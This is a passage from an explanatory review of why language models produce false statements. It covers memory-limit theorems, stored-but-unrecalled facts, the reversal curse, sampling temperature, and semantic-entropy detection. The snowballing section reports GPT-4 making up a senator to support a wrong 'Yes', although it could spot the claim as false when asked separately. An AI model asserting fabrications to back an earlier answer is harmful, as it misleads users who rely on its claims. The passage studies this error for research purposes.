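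This is why no confidence threshold helps. A developer could have the model abstain whenever its score is below some threshold. If the threshold is above x*, the model abstains on every true fact. If it is at or below x*, the model asserts every true fact, along with the full share q* of falsehoods. The same applies to any later check that uses only the score.

How confident the model looks depends on how training weighs the two kinds of error. If facts count λ times as much as falsehoods in the average penalty, the shared score that minimizes the penalty is x* = λ/(λ + q*). With q* at 1/32 and equal weights, this score is 32/33, or 97%, and the wrong dates look almost certain. If each of the 365 dates counted once, λ would be 1/364 and the shared score only about 8%, which is accurate for one right date among about twelve candidates. The theorem holds in both cases, but the model looks overconfident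 only in the first.

Forgetting can help if training allows for it from the start. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original theorem, set a limit for models that accept only a share α of the true facts. With R bits of information per fact, the share of falsehoods they accept is at least

2^(−(R + h(α))/α),

where h(α) measures the uncertainty about which facts the model accepts. It is zero if the model accepts all of them and 1 bit if it accepts half. At 5 bits per birthday, a model that accepted only half the true dates could bring the share of accepted falsehoods down from 1/32 to 1/4,096. That is about one wrong date for every eleven people, compared with eleven wrong dates for every person. Guo and Li describe a filter that comes close to this limit. But a developer can't get there by setting a threshold on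 a model that has already arranged its scores in the way described above.

### Random strings, ID numbers and book numbers

Guo and Li tested whether real networks behave like this by training very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 weights. Each training step used all of these strings as facts and an equal number of new random strings as falsehoods.

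When the true strings had scores close together, some of the false strings had equally high scores, as the theorem predicts. Giving the facts more weight in training improved recall but also raised the scores of more falsehoods. When the facts had little weight, both groups of scores spread out, which the theorem does not predict. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's design.

They also compared the information in the scores with the theorem's minimum for the same errors. The models used about 12% more than that and, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, stored close to 2 bits per weight. In one run the scores carried 1.8 bits per string, against a minimum of 1.6. At 1.6 bits the formula gives a q* of about one third, so these models were extremely short of memory.

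Guo and Li ran a more realistic test on Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with 2 billion weights. They froze these weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In some runs the model had to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit ID numbers, and in others 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs it had to reject began with the same four digits as real ones and had valid check digits.

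All twelve runs used 14–22% more information than the minimum. The scores fitted the predicted pattern less well than in the small models, but again many falsehoods scored as high as the facts. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not reduce the memory needed, even for ISBNs. The false ISBNs followed the same rules as the real ones, so knowing the rules did not help the model tell them apart.

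These experiments support the theorem's account of how a network judges statements when it is short of memory, but they are less like what an assistant does. Half of the training examples were falsehoods labeled as such, and the model only had to score each example. An assistant has to write an answer, and its pretraining text doesn't come with such labels. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on text in the ordinary way, with more memory than it needed, and it was less confident about people who weren't in its training data. The exact tie between facts and falsehoods may therefore occur only when memory is very limited.

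### Missing facts and blurred facts in one formula

The theorem by Guo and Li leaves out facts that the training data never contained. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine both kinds of error. They consider N questions, each with K possible answers, of which one is correct at random. The model has seen the answers to M of the questions, has B bits in which to store them, and must answer everything. Its error rate, ℰ, then satisfies

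ℰ ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

The second part is the cost of missing facts. On a question whose answer it never saw, the model can only guess, and it is wrong with a probability of 1 − 1/K. The first part is the cost of compression. Here δ*(r) is the lowest error rate possible on facts the model has seen, when it has r bits for each. It comes from a standard result in information theory, by which an error rate of D takes at least

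log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

bits per fact. Perfect recall takes the full log₂ K bits, and guessing takes none.

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. This assumes that the model doesn't have to use memory to record which questions it has seen, which makes its task easier. Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum error rate when a memory of this size has to store more facts. With 50 facts, it has 3.2 bits for each, and the minimum error rate on those facts is 1.1%. The minimum rises to 65% with 500 facts and 79% with 2,000, not far below the 90% error rate of pure guessing.

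Spreading memory over all the answers still improves overall accuracy. With 5,000 questions, storing 48 answers perfectly and guessing the rest gives an error rate of 89.1%, while spreading the same 160 bits over all 5,000 answers lowers it to 83.1%. A model that has to answer every question therefore does better by storing a little information about every answer than by storing a few answers perfectly. If it could abstain, it could store the 48 answers perfectly, answer only those questions, and make no errors.

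Wang and colleagues then taught made-up facts to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Each fact linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They again trained only an adapter, and varied its size through a setting called the rank. The table gives the model's share of wrong answers on the facts it had been taught. The temperature was zero, so the model always produced its most likely answer.

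| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Recall got worse as the number of facts grew, though a larger adapter delayed the decline. Three other models, with 30 to 32 billion weights, showed the same decline with adapters of rank 16. The training data contained all of these facts, so gaps in the data cannot explain the errors.

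A full memory probably can't explain them either. The largest set of facts contains only about 95,000 bits. The rank-4 adapter that Guo and Li used on a much smaller model already had 208,896 weights, so the rank-64 adapter here must have had millions. It needed to store only a small fraction of a bit in each weight, but it got 71% of the answers wrong. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, in two wordings, which again suggests too little repetition. Wang and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for memory and do not claim that the results match their formula in detail.

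### Is memory really short?

All of these theorems assume a fixed amount of memory for random facts, and no one knows what that amount is for a large model. Guo and Li argue that it is much smaller than one would expect from the number of weights. Developers use training methods that discourage pure memorisation, because it tends to make a model worse on new text. A model also learns grammar and other common patterns first, because they lower the training penalty far more than any single birthday does, and only the remaining memory is available for rare facts.

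As evidence, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2025) with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million weights reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. For people who appeared less often than a certain threshold, the models wrote profiles that were grammatical but wrong. Lossy storage would produce results like these, but the low accuracy on people seen four times may again reflect too little repetition rather than a lack of space.

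Guo and Li's theorem allows for this, because it defines the budget as the amount of information about the facts that ends up in the weights, whatever kept that amount low. But this definition means the theorem predicts less. To work out how many false birthdays a real model would accept, one would need to know how many bits it had stored about birthdays, and no one can infer that from its size. The theorem does make a clear prediction for a model that can search, since that model no longer depends on its own weights for the facts.

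Real facts are also less random than the theorems assume. A person's birthplace is a good clue to their nationality and first language, so a model doesn't need to store all three separately. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such links with questions in which each underlying fact determined ten answers. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. With 28,672 questions, it was 56.3% instead of 86.6%. Lossy storage should therefore do the most damage to facts that nothing else helps to predict, such as birthdays, ISBNs and the exact wording of titles.

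A model also needs memory to store the rules themselves. Xu and colleagues split the information that a model takes from its training data into general rules, facts that don't follow from the rules, and traces of which examples happened to be in the data. All three take up the same limited memory, so a model can learn the rules perfectly and still lack the room to tell true birthdays from false ones. In their experiments, extra training on facts that followed from the rules did not always help with the facts that didn't. Larger models did better on both.

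Some tests suggest that very large models have stored nearly all well-known facts in some form. If so, loss in storage would explain fewer of their errors. One of Wang and colleagues' results shows how hard it is to tell loss from a failure of recall. They taught 2,048 facts to a version of the open model Qwen with 32 billion weights that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The model got 5.2% of the facts wrong when asked directly, 19.6% when the questions were reworded, and 23.8% when the wording changed more. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had stored some facts too imprecisely to recall them when the wording changed. But the weights were the same in every case, and for many of these facts they contained enough information to produce the right answer to at least one form of the question.

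## The view that the fact is stored but not recalled

A third explanation is that the weights store the right answer but the model fails to retrieve it when asked, much as a person can know a name but be unable to recall it. If so, a model that answers one question about a fact incorrectly should get the fact right in response to a different prompt, without more training.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make the fullest case for this view. Their example is the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An ordinary accuracy score treats this failure the same as that of a model that never learned the fact. The researchers compare a fact missing from the weights to an empty shelf, and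 a failure to recall a stored fact to a lost key.

### Completing the text and answering the question

They built WikiProfile to separate the two cases. The test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, or whether the weights hold the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The text does not contain the answer, but it resembles the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining.

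Another four questions, asked without the article, test what the researchers call knowledge. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two reverse the question by asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four questions repeat these as multiple choice.

Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models and collected eight answers to every question. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knows a fact if it passes all four questions that come without the article. If a model encodes a fact but doesn't know it, they count that as a failure of recall. They tested knowledge with and without reasoning, but tested encoding only without it, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

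The table gives the share of facts in each group for four of the models. It leaves out a few facts that a model did not encode but got right by reasoning.

| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
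| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The larger of the two Gemma models stored far more facts than the smaller one, but it also had more facts that it stored and did not recall.

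Nearly all of these failures were false answers. The researchers ignored partly right answers and refusals to answer when grading, and report that these made up less than 5%. However, they told the models to give only the answer, which may have discouraged the models from declining.

### How much of the gap is recall?

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, and as knowing it if it passes all four of the others. These rules would create a gap between facts encoded and facts known even if all six questions were equally hard. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 96% of the facts and know only 41%. The true effect is smaller, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next. Calderon and colleagues chose these rules deliberately, arguing that a single success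 is enough to show that the fact is in the weights, whereas knowledge should not depend on how someone asks.

Comparing only the encoding questions with the two direct questions avoids much of the problem, because they all have the same answer, in this case Bobby Paterson. GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed on about 17%, compared with about 35% under the full definition. About half of the gap therefore remains when the reversed questions are left out.

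Wording does not seem to explain what remains. The researchers compared questions that closely followed the article with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Rewording raised the error rate in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but they had taught each fact in only two wordings, while most Wikipedia facts probably appear in many different wordings in pretraining text.

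The encoding questions also supply about 100 words of context, which can narrow the possible answers. If a model has stored a name imperfectly, the context may make up for the missing detail. The model could then complete the article correctly but fail on the question without that context. WikiProfile would count this as a failure of recall, although it could equally be described as a failure of storage. The 95–98% figure is therefore best understood as the share of facts for which the weights hold enough information to produce the answer when the prompt gives a lot of help.

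That figure applies to well-documented facts. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training text, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other sources. A model could encode almost everything in WikiProfile and still not encode a birthday that appeared only in a single obituary.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all the facts in both groups, 94.5% of the rare ones and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

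Some errors on rare facts that earlier researchers attributed to poor learning may therefore be failures of recall. This is more plausible for recent large models than for the older ones in those experiments. In the smaller Gemma models, the difference in encoding between rare and popular facts was much larger, and a model like BLOOM probably resembled them more than it resembled Gemini 3 Pro.

### Reversed questions

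The Oasis example is a case of the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues named and first described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

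GPT-4's training text is not public, so Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 named the right person 96.7% of the time when a question followed the order of the training sentence, but its accuracy was close to zero when the order was reversed. For facts that put the name first, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. A model can reverse the sentence without trouble when it is in the prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic.

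Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of the reversal curse in GPT-5, which recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple choice, though, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall.

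An earlier experiment casts doubt on this conclusion. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on descriptions of the same kind of invented celebrities. When the training sentences put the name first, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked it out of four options 65–78% of the time. When the sentences put the description first, the models scored 85–94% at producing the name and did no better than chance at picking it from the options.

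Lin and colleagues explain this odd result by showing that the models tend to start from names. A model given four names can recall what it learned about each and pick the one that fits the description. This requires only the link from name to description, which is the direction it was trained on. Choosing the right name in a multiple-choice question therefore doesn't show that the weights also hold the link from description to name.

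More recent evidence suggests that the weights often don't hold the fact a model fails to recall. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two training methods that have the model fill in blanked-out parts of a sentence. On invented celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 86% with one method and 45% with the other. It went back to zero if training never required the model to predict the first item in the sentence. Inside the successful models, a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries rather than one fact usable in either direction. The models were small, and the tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two entries.

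The reversal curse is to be expected in an associative memory. Training on "A is B" makes A a key that retrieves B, but it does not make B a key for A. If the training text states a fact in only one direction, a reversed question may fail because the link it needs was never stored. Well-known facts usually appear in both directions, but one direction may be much rarer. Berglund and colleagues suspect that few texts mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son. If they are right, the reversal curse arises partly because one direction is rare in the training text, and GPT-5's 17% failure rate on direct questions is better evidence for failures of recall.

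### How the right answer loses to a rival

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave 500 of Mallen and colleagues' questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When the first token of the right answer did not get the highest score, they looked for the answer inside the network.

A model normally computes token scores only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same final step to the vectors in earlier layers, to see which tokens already score highest there. Ruscio and Thompson counted a right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other cities. By this measure, the right answer was readable in 23–42% of the failures.

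To check that this was more than chance, they also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to find the right token. It succeeded in 27–31% of cases, compared with 10–15% for a probe trained on random labels. The logit lens, the probe and a third method agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so which answers count as readable depends a good deal on the method.

Whether the model writes the right token depends on the selection margin, the token's final score minus the score of its strongest rival. Each score is the sum of a baseline b, which the token gets on average over all the questions, and a part c that comes from the particular question. This gives

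margin = (b_right − b_rival) + (c_right − c_rival).

Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of someone born in Leeds. "Leeds" has a baseline score of 4 and the question adds 6, while "London" has a baseline of 7 and the question adds 5. The question adds one point more to "Leeds", but "London" still has the higher total, 12 to 10. The margin is −2, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write "London".

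The baseline favoured the rival in 67–82% of the failures, and tokens that are common in ordinary text tended to have higher baselines. This may be one reason wrong answers are often better known than the right ones. But common tokens are only a small part of the problem, since the right token came first in just 2–5% of the failures when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the final vector associated with token frequency.

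They then raised the right token's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This ranked the token first in 83–92% of the failures, but the complete answer was right in only 30–38%. A model that ranks "Charles" first may still not continue with "Darwin", because many names begin with the same token and each later token must also outrank the alternatives.

The 83–92% figure is weak evidence that the models had stored the answers. The researchers had to know the right token to make the change, and a large enough change would put almost any token first, including a false one. Readable answers were also no easier to recover than the others, though they might have been if they had only narrowly lost to another token.

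In another, more convincing experiment, they found 18 to 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one prompt layout but not in another. They copied the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the network. The model then favored the correct first token in 56–89% of these cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. In these cases the weights clearly held enough to produce the answer, and the layout determined whether the model gave it. The samples are small, and the experiment shows only that such failures happen, not that they are common.

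### Answers that never come out

A model could store a fact and never state it, however often someone asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model.

A model's knowledge of a fact can be measured by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output, for example the probability of generating the answer, or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe applied to the model's internal vectors. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output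 does.

The probe did better for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe still ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

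On 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the model's answers. This limits how much repeated attempts can help. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among them.

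These results show that the models' internal vectors carry information about which answers are right, but it is less clear that the models could use it to answer. The probe works on vectors that the model computes from the question and a proposed answer together, so this is closer to recognition than to recall. Reading "Volvo Buses" may bring out facts about the company that the question alone does not, just as the options do in a multiple-choice test. The researchers also trained the probe on answers labeled right or wrong, so it may pick up signals that don't affect what the model writes.

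### Reasoning as an aid to recall

If reasoning helps a model recall a fact, the fact must have been at least partly available. But it is unclear why reasoning helps with a question like where Oasis first played, which has no steps to work through. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts when they reasoned. They therefore rule out the explanation that reasoning helps these models mainly by making their answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent.

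In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two other causes in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Each additional token gives the network another round of calculation before it answers. On the first set, the benefit began to shrink when the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

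The second cause is that related facts help the model recall the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt without the tenth king, and the model still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with the same amount of filler, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, the model did better with the facts it had recalled than with filler of similar length. When it reasons, the model in effect gives itself the kind of context that WikiProfile supplies in its encoding questions.

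The model can also make up facts in its reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but remained. On the first set, keeping only attempts that recalled facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

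## The view that random sampling produces the error

The explanations so far concern the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. A fourth explanation is that the error arises in the next step, when the program picks a token. The program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes picks a wrong token even when the model gives the right one the highest probability. One wrong token can make a whole statement false. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, give the example of "Barack Obama was born in 1961", which becomes false if the program draws "1962" instead of "1961".

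### Temperature

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every token's score by T before it applies the softmax, so a token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and raising it evens out the probabilities. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program instead always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

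Suppose a model has to name the city where someone was born, and only three tokens are in the running.

| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 2.0 | 51% | 67% | 100% |
| Paris | 1.5 | 31% | 24% | 0% |
| Nice | 1.0 | 19% | 9% | 0% |

If the right answer is Lyon, lowering the temperature reduces the error. The model is wrong 49% of the time at T = 1, about a third of the time at T = 0.5, and never at T = 0 (greedy decoding). If the right answer is Paris, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate. It is right 31% of the time at T = 1, 24% of the time at T = 0.5, and never at T = 0.

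Random sampling causes a false answer only if greedy decoding would have produced the right one. Even then, sampling can pick a wrong answer only if the model has given wrong answers some probability. If the correct answer, Lyon, had a probability of 99.9%, sampling at T = 1 would produce a wrong answer once in a thousand times. Rarity, lossy storage and failed recall can explain why the probability is spread over several answers, and sampling then makes an error more likely.

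How much error random sampling adds depends on what the model knows. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that over many questions like this one its top answer is right 51% of the time, the next 31% and the last 19%. Greedy decoding always gives the top answer and is wrong on 49% of the questions. Sampling at T = 1 is right only when the draw matches the truth, which has a probability of 0.51² + 0.31² + 0.19², or about 39%. Its error rate is therefore 61%, of which randomness accounts for 12 points. If the model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, sampling adds no error, because the one arbitrary date that greedy decoding produces is just as likely to be wrong. Sampling also adds little error when the model is nearly certain and right, and it adds the most when the model has partial knowledge.

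### Randomness against repetition

Lee and colleagues measured the effect in five base models with 126 million to 530 billion weights. The models continued a given sentence, and the researchers counted the names in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, p. With p at 0.8 and T at 1, a program using the table above would exclude Nice and choose between Lyon and Paris.

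In the largest model, 33.3% of the names were errors under nucleus sampling with p at 0.9, compared with 20.9% under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding made the text repetitive. Given a sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, the model wrote an estimate of new cases in the United States and then kept repeating it. Repetition may account for part of the gain in accuracy, since a model that keeps repeating one correct sentence makes no new errors.

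To get more variety without all of the errors, Lee and colleagues proposed factual nucleus sampling, which reduces the randomness as a sentence goes on. They reasoned that the opening of a sentence rarely makes it false. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still end truthfully, and the error came only when the model added "a Lutheran minister". For the t-th token of each sentence, their method sets p to

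pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

where λ controls how fast the value falls and ω is its lower limit. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the value falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.3 at the twelfth, and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, these settings lowered the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%, not far above the 39.9% of greedy decoding. Only 7.1% of the continuations fell into repetition, compared with 33.1% under greedy decoding.

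The researchers also looked at the errors the largest model still made without any randomness. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, although Nicholas Sparks wrote it. Forman writes similar books, so the error looks like the interference between related facts that one would expect from lossy storage. The sentence about Witwer's father also came from greedy decoding.

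### Temperature in recent tests

Later measurements seem to conflict. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, in every model and on every set of questions. Two small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights held up better. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, once at T = 0 and once at T = 1. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, no more than chance would produce. One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave complete answers to 15.8% of the questions at T = 0 and 16.0% at T = 1.

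The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* used only questions that each model had already answered correctly. These resemble the case in which Lyon is right, where sampling can do little except introduce errors. A set of hard questions also includes cases like Paris, where sampling sometimes produces a correct answer that greedy decoding never does, so gains and losses can partly cancel. Recent models may also give so much probability to one answer that sampling at T = 1 seldom picks another.

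Temperature also matters little when a model answers from supplied documents, though that is a different task from answering from memory. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, and a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. A model's results at its best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, does not treat a lower temperature as a remedy. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it cannot supply a fact that the weights lack.

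### How one wrong token leads to others

A language model continues from its own earlier tokens, so a wrong token near the beginning can lead it to build the rest of the answer on a falsehood. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*.

Researchers asked GPT-4 and an older ChatGPT model yes-or-no questions that a model could answer wrongly only by making up facts to support its answer. One set of 500 questions asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university. The right answer was always no, but GPT-4 answered wrongly 87% of the time and then had to name a senator to support its answer. For New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, it named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether Hale had attended that university, GPT-4 correctly replied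 that he went to Bowdoin College. Across this set and two others, on prime numbers and flight connections, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and the ChatGPT model recognised 67%.

The models made these errors because they answered before writing out the information needed to decide. Both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and after "Yes", the most likely continuation is a name rather than a retraction. When prompted to think step by step, neither model made any errors on the senator questions. The 87% error rate somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that tends to answer yes will do badly on a set where the answer is always no.

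Zhang and colleagues found snowballing even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. An unlucky draw could start snowballing, but in their test the wrong "Yes" was already the most likely token. When they repeated the test at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, the average error rates stayed within two percentage points of the original ones.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using Claude with web search to check each claim. The main comparison covers only answers that contained both true and false claims, which leaves out subjects the model knew nothing about. In the largest model, the next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio was only 1.08 in the smallest model, whose claims were mostly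 false whether the previous claim was true or false. On a smaller set of prompts, the ratio also stayed above 1 under greedy decoding. Snowballing may not explain all of this, because neighboring claims often concern the same obscure part of a subject.

In a further experiment, Chakrabarti tested whether the choice of tokens matters by comparing a model with a larger one from the same family. Where their probabilities differed sharply, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of tokens on which the disagreement was far from its average, while keeping the average the same. In six models from three families, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. Many false claims seem to depend on which tokens the program picks along the way. But the larger model was used to identify which tokens to avoid, so part of the improvement may come from its better knowledge.

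Sampling can therefore amplify errors in a long answer, because it gives unlikely wrong tokens a chance to appear, and each one that does can make further errors more likely.

### What repeated answers reveal

Differences between sampled answers can also show what a model doesn't know. In OpenAI's test with Kalai's birthday, any one of the three wrong dates would have looked like a remembered fact, but together they show that DeepSeek-V3 had no firm answer. If it had given one date a probability of 90%, the chance of three different answers would have been less than 3%. If it had spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, the chance would have been more than 99%. Three attempts cannot rule out a weaker preference for one date, since a model that gave a date a probability of 50% could still produce three different answers up to half the time.

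Under greedy decoding, the model would have given the same date each time. The date would have had no better basis, but the repeated answer would have seemed to confirm it to a user who asked again to check.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of check into a measurement. They had a model answer the same question ten times at T = 1, then grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model, GPT-3.5, judged. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. Without the grouping, differences in wording would look like uncertainty about the fact. The last step is to add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, scale the totals so that they add up to 1, and calculate

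semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

When a model's probabilities are not available, a simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03. If they all mean different things, it is 2.30, the maximum.

When asked repeatedly about the function of the stard10 protein, which carries lipids, a Llama 2 model variously answered that it inhibits a signaling pathway, organizes the cell's skeleton, inhibits an enzyme in meiosis and regulates lipid metabolism. All four answers were equally fluent, and semantic entropy correctly flagged the question. It did not flag the model's consistent answer that fado music comes from Portugal. It wrongly flagged a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service because some answers gave the full date of 1 October 1998 and others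 only the year, and the program counted these as different meanings.

The researchers tested the method on six models and five sets of questions. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, semantic entropy scored the right one better 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 69% for entropy without grouping and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The researchers also adapted the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little online coverage. A program broke each biography into single claims, turned each claim into questions and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The spread of the answers again identified false claims better than asking the model directly did. Comparing only two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did in their *Nature* experiment, takes less computation.

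Here randomness helps detect the error but does not cause it. Random sampling makes the ten answers vary, but their meanings can differ only because the model has spread its probability over several meanings. Farquhar and colleagues conclude from these results that such arbitrary answers make up a large part of the models' errors. They add that their method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

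More randomness does not necessarily make the sign clearer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that, between 0.3 and 1.2, higher temperatures generally spread the answers over more meanings but did not consistently improve detection. Some of the added variety was unrelated to whether the model knew the answer. Snowballing also weakens the sign. Once a falsehood is in the text, the model's next claims tend to fit it, so they vary less. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in an answer. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as numerous.

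### Wrong answers that stay the same

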